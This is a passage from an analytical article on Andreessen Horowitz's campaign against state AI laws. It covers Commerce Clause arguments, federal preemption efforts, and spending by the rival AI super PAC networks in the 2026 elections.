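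Colorado's law is the firm's best example. As enacted, it covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and it did not exempt small developers. The hiring startup would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, give its customers detailed documentation, and tell the attorney general if it found that its product had discriminated. But Colorado's governor wanted the law amended when he signed it, and the legislature delayed it in 2025. Engine reports that broad laws of this kind lost ground in 2026 to narrower rules on particular products, such as chatbots. States have hesitated over the laws that would burden startups most, and the frontier laws largely spare startups.

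### The Commerce Clause

Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that some state AI laws may be unconstitutional even if Congress does nothing. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

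The dormant Commerce Clause plainly forbids states to favor their own businesses over those of other states. For laws that treat both alike, courts use a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes in the state rather than at its plant across the border in California, mainly so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The company would have had to build a new packing plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the company and held that a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

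*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, even if they were raised in other states, and the Court upheld the ban. Three justices would have stopped using the *Pike* test for laws like this one, but six wanted to keep it. Perault and Ramaswamy write that a majority found the burden on commerce insufficient, but only four justices did. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the burden was substantial, and voted for California because she thought judges could not weigh economic costs against moral concern for animals.

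That makes *Ross* somewhat better for a16z than the firm's article suggests. The case is worse for the firm in another respect, because all nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that affect business elsewhere. Courts can still strike down a law that directly controls transactions in other states. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 appeals court decision against a Minnesota law that regulated the price of drugs sold outside Minnesota, but requiring a company to publish a safety framework is very different from controlling its prices.

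The article's best argument is that some AI developers cannot escape a state's law by leaving its market. A pork producer could follow California's rule everywhere, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. The developer of an open-weight model cannot keep downloaded copies out of New York, even if the license forbids using them there. Many AI products are also free, so a developer may have no price to raise. These points are weaker for a company that runs its model on its own servers and can refuse customers in a particular state.

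Even so, the firm would have to show that the burden clearly exceeds the benefit. In *Ross*, the dissenting justices pointed to costs of $290 million to $348 million, and the challenge still failed. If ten frontier developers each spent $5 million a year to comply with a safety law, the total would be $50 million, about a sixth of the lower figure. A judge would then have to weigh that sum against a lower risk of harms such as a deadly cyberattack.

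Perault and Ramaswamy answer that the benefit is close to nothing because the laws only demand procedures. They say that neither AB 1018 nor the RAISE Act contains "a single provision" that strengthens protection against unsafe AI. But the RAISE Act, in the version they discuss, does more than demand procedures. They quote its requirement that developers put safeguards in place to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they complain that it could block the release of a model.

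One argument for a federal rule is political and does not depend on any court. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a strict law in a large state can shape the model everyone uses. People in Ohio can therefore be affected by a California law even though they cannot vote out the legislators who passed it. That is a good reason for Congress to write the rules for frontier models, but it leaves open what the rules should be.

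### The moratorium and the executive order

The first serious attempt at preemption contained no federal safety rules. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into a large budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to keep it there. Budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but their provisions must concern money, so Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband funds. On July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank that opposed it, attributes the defeat to procedural trouble and vague wording that reached further than Cruz's team had publicly claimed.

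Critics' main objection was that the ban would remove state rules without replacing them. This was true of safety duties for developers, since no federal law imposed any, though general laws would still have covered fraud and discrimination. By a16z's own count, Congress passed no AI laws in 2024, while the states passed more than 100. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that federal inaction does not give the states a "blank check," but this leaves open who would regulate a dangerous model in the meantime.

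Other opponents see value in having many laws. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Pluribus News that he wants states to try different approaches and find out "what works best." That is a good plan for hiring software, since states can compare results, but it suits frontier models less well. If a developer follows the strictest state's rule everywhere, nobody can see how the milder rules would have worked.

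Republicans circulated preemption language again in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December President Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, his told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, as an opinion article in Fortune (2026) noted with approval. It also threatened to withhold federal funds from states that did not comply, The Daily Upside reported. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

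Bloomberg reported that a16z had helped influence the order's contents. In Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), current and former aides said the firm was regularly the first outside group that top White House officials called when considering moves that could affect AI companies. They usually called Collin McCune, its chief lobbyist in Washington. According to the Revolving Door Project, one former official told Bloomberg that McCune had veto power over AI proposals.

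The access seems real, but "veto" probably overstates it. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use one of its models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. LawAI, a legal research institute, called this a de facto licensing regime for frontier AI. McCune had warned against licensing two months earlier.

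### The firm's proposal for Congress

A week after Trump signed the order, a16z published its own plan for a federal law, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. Its nine parts include money for research and worker training, protections for children, and stronger enforcement of existing laws against people who use AI to commit crimes or discriminate. Developers of powerful base models would have to disclose who built the model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, the languages it supports, and its terms of use. Less powerful models would be exempt.

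The firm compares this list to a nutrition label. The list would help a customer choose a product, but it wouldn't show whether the model can help someone make a virus. The roadmap suggests that a government office could test models for such abilities, but it does not call for developers to run safety tests, report incidents or hire auditors. It justifies restraint partly by claiming that AI creates no additional cyber risk overall, since it helps both attackers and defenders. That doesn't follow, because AI may help one side more than the other. If attackers became three times as capable and defenders twice as capable, the defenders would be worse off.

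The roadmap would bar states from regulating how companies develop models, which would probably override most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still regulate harmful uses of AI, including in consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health, and their courts could still hear lawsuits over injuries. States could also take the lead in some fields, such as insurance and education.

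This division weakens the argument about startups. The hiring startup's customers would still face different state rules on discrimination, and a chatbot company would still face different state rules on children. Much of the patchwork that burdens small companies would survive, while the largest developers would no longer be subject to the laws written for them. The roadmap addresses laws like SB 1047 better than it addresses the startup killer that Andreessen described, though a startup that trains its own models would gain something.

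### Federal bills with safety duties

In 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that was close to the firm's position. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones" (quoted in the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*). On a16z's policy podcast, *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, Perault was pleased that the framework contained few rules on development. But Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) predicted that it would struggle to pass Congress, where preemption had repeatedly failed.

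Later proposals asked more of developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill that would override state laws for three years. The time limit partly addresses the fear of a permanent gap in regulation, because the states would get their powers back if the federal rule proved too weak. One safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

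In September the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the bill would combine the preemption a16z wanted with duties on developers that the firm has opposed since 2023.

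The White House also sought voluntary commitments from the companies and announced an accord on September 29. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord places no duties on startups, and it cannot override state laws because it is not a law.

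On November 30, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress for five kinds of regulation, but his ideas had a "chilly reception" outside his company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, a venture investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026).

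Anthropic's earlier framework, published in June, covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, Quartz (2026) reported. That gives Sacks little support if he meant that the rules would overwhelm startups with paperwork. McCune made a better version of the objection on the podcast in April. He described a system in which the ten biggest labs devise the safety benchmarks, a regulator approves them, and a startup then has to compete under rules its rivals wrote. An exemption for small companies does not fully answer this objection, because a successful startup eventually outgrows the exemption.

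Companies that help write their own rules can also make them too weak. In October a draft of Anthropic's federal bill leaked, and safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the company was willing to fix details but had not acknowledged the draft's central problem.

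By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI laws. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) warned in August that the dispute over preemption could block safety legislation that both parties otherwise supported. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

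## The Leading the Future super PACs and the 2026 elections

In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support politicians who support startups and oppose those who don't. In August 2025 they acted on that promise by helping fund a new super PAC, Leading the Future, along with OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other technology investors. It planned to spend money in the 2026 congressional elections supporting candidates who want light regulation of AI and opposing some who want more.

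### How the network works

Leading the Future raises most of the network's money and passes much of it to two other super PACs. Think Big spends in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began running ads in mid-October 2026 for candidates who favor data centers, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on federal filings. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns against stricter AI regulation and does not have to name its donors.

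Having an arm for each party lets the same donors appeal to different voters in different ways. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that before a Republican primary in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior." The ad did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination, but his victory is weak evidence of what those voters think of AI laws.

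The network copied Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC that a16z also funded, and the two share a strategist. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, describes Fairshake's method as building a huge cash reserve, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and helping allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts."

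Leading the Future's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, say they judge candidates by their commitment to "a national regulatory framework on AI" that creates jobs and protects users and families. The news outlet NOTUS calls that phrase an industry euphemism for blocking state AI laws. After the early primaries, the network claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, and Moffatt told Fox News that this success had allowed it to expand into more races.

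### Donors, pledges and payments

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), a page in its campaign finance tracker, puts the main super PAC's total at $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. About two-thirds of that came from a16z's two founders.

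In April, the network announced a much larger sum of over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That total included affiliated groups, some of which, such as Build American AI, do not report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). It may also have included pledges that had not yet been paid. The network launched with a reported $100 million but raised only $50.8 million in 2025, according to filings described in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

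Citation Needed counts $80.8 million raised by all the network's federal committees. Nearly $60 million of the announced total therefore has no donor named in these filings, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it was undisclosed gifts and how much was pledges. The difference matters because donors can break pledges. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman pulled a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, which became public in the fall of 2026.

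It is also hard to see who received the money. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A super PAC must report whom it pays, but if it pays a shell company that then pays consultants and advertising firms, the public may see only the shell company's name. A watchdog group alleges that the arrangement broke FEC disclosure rules by hiding who was paid. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

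### Public First and Anthropic

A network called Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Two politicians who used to serve in Congress lead it, the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah. Like Leading the Future, it has one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, supports state AI laws and opposes federal efforts to freeze them "without adequate federal safeguards," Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported.

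The two networks disagree less than their ads might suggest. According to a CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both want some guardrails, including protections for children, and differ most over whether a federal standard should override state laws. Public First accepts the idea of federal regulation but does not want states to lose their powers before strong federal rules exist.

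Public First also depends heavily on one company, Anthropic. By August 2026 the company had given Public First Action $40 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million of his own to a Public First super PAC. Anthropic would have to obey the rules that Public First wants, but it could still be one of Andreessen's Bootleggers if those rules cost smaller rivals more.

Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, but the restriction has limited value. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was spending heavily on a House primary in New York, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check whose money it sent. Even if Anthropic's gifts paid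 only for research and lobbying, they would free other donors' money for campaigns.

Public First's side outspent its opponents. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million in spending by super PACs that want stronger AI rules and $27.9 million by their opponents. Citation Needed gives a higher figure for Leading the Future's network, $37.6 million across 50 races, but that is still less than the $44.4 million spent by the other side.

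### The race against Alex Bores

The two networks fought their most expensive battle over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers. He ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, the seat Representative Jerry Nadler was leaving. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him through Think Big. Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Fortune, 2026). Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

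Sledge gives a lower total of $21.3 million for the two AI networks. Subtracting the $8.1 million spent against Bores leaves about $13 million spent for him, nearly $2 million less than Sataua's figure. Neither article explains the gap. Sataua's figure may include super PACs outside the Public First network that also supported Bores, or the two counts may have used filings from different dates. On either count, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by at least $5 million.

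He lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In the fall Lasher called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future could say that it had helped keep an author of the state's AI law out of Congress, but the winner also supported regulating AI.

According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin wants stricter AI laws, so he has reason to describe the attack as a blunder. Bores later said that the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI." The attacks probably did make Bores better known, but so did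 his own campaign and millions of dollars in favorable advertising, so nobody can tell how much the attacks alone changed the result.

When asked about the result, Vlasto did not claim credit and said Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails."

### The general election

After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although its network still held $34 million. It ultimately spent about $10 million on those races, mostly on candidates in safe seats, according to a WIRED analysis cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge's sources thought the industry had realized how unpopular it was. Supporting safe incumbents can also earn the gratitude of members of Congress, which may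 be useful later even if the money did not change the result.

That money did not always go to reliable allies. Hashim and Irwin noted that the network spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

The largest exception to this caution was Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race. American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million to support her, some of it in her primary runoff. Other counts range from $3.2 million to $5.2 million, and late filings probably explain some of the difference. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

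The table shows some of the closest races where either network spent money. The amounts come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Candidate | Party | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | Republican | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Montana 1st | Republican | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
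| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina 1st | Republican | Leading the Future | $509,000, in her primary | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz, Florida 25th | Democrat | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Scott Singer, Florida 25th | Republican | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Rhett Marques, Alabama 2nd | Republican | Public First | $960,000, in his primary | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Senate | Republican | Public First | $274,000 | Won |
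| Manny Rutinel, Colorado 8th | Democrat | Public First | $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

The candidates' party explains these results better than the AI groups' spending does. Both Democrats won and five of the six Republicans lost, whichever network had helped them, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First, although the Republican had received more than three times as much from the AI groups. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, also won a House seat with Public First's help.

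Gage concludes that Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races it entered. She mentions Moskowitz's win but does not count his race as competitive, although he won by only about five points. If it is counted, the network won one race in four. Buckhout is also a doubtful case, because the network's money had helped her in a primary that she won.

Graham's defeat was partly about AI, or at least about data centers. In a May Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, and on election day voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost had records favorable to AI. That figure is hard to interpret without the same count for the Republicans who won. If most of them had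 similar records, the result would show mainly that Republicans had a bad year.

### Why a high win rate can mislead

Super PACs often advertise the share of their candidates who win, but they can raise that share by backing people who would have won anyway. Fairshake's spokesman, for example, said that its side had won 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

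If Fairshake had backed the same 74 favorites and chosen its side in the other 18 races by flipping a coin, it could have expected 83 wins in 92 races (74 + 9), or 90%. By White's count, it won 84, or 91%. Its win rate is therefore almost no evidence of whether the money changed any results.

About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to supporting losing candidates or opposing winning ones. Measuring by dollars is useful because a group can spend little on safe races and a lot on close ones, but it does not prove that the money failed. A super PAC may spend most where its candidate is in trouble, and ads that narrow a defeat from ten points to four have had an effect even though the candidate lost.

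### Whether the money frightens legislators

Defenders of such spending can reply that it should be judged by whether it deters other legislators, not by election results. If a network spends $8 million against one legislator who wrote an AI law, a hundred others may decide not to write one, and it then matters little whether the target loses. The crypto industry openly encouraged legislators' fear of becoming targets. After the 2024 elections, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

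The theory is plausible, and the crypto industry's experience offers some support for it. In 2025, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. Members of both parties voted for it. But President Trump wanted the law too, so fear of Fairshake was not the only possible reason for their votes.

Deterrence is hard to observe because it mostly works by keeping legislators from introducing bills. Researchers could test for it by comparing legislators who face a contested primary with similar colleagues who are retiring and have little to fear from attack ads. If the first group became less willing to sponsor AI safety bills after August 2025 and the second did not, that would be good evidence of fear. Researchers could also look for sponsors who withdrew after the network threatened them, or ask former staff members why a bill was dropped. A legislator's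 vote after accepting the network's help is weaker evidence, because the network chooses people who already agree with it.

The known cases give the deterrence argument little support. Lasher saw what happened to Bores and still called for strong federal regulation. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his state Senate race in June. But these politicians spoke up, and any who were frightened into silence would be much harder to find.

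Public First has also changed legislators' incentives. As long as such a group exists, sponsoring an AI law can attract financial support as well as attacks. Bores drew more than $8 million in attacks in his race, but also at least $13 million in support. The candidates Fairshake opposed in 2024 had no comparable group to defend them.

### Plans for 2028

Some people close to the network's funding had doubts before the November elections. Conway regretted his donation, according to his aide Jay Carney, and Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported. OpenAI's president, Brockman, was one of the network's largest donors, and the staff revolt over his donation gave Altman a reason to distance the company from the network. But the election results a few weeks later were consistent with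 Altman's claim.

Leading the Future told Politico, in a statement quoted by Gage, that its work is "a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares." Hashim and Irwin expect it to return with a much more partisan strategy, which would mean giving up the Fairshake model of supporting both parties. Leading the Future ended the 2026 campaign with just over $20 million, enough for two more attacks on the scale of the one against Bores.
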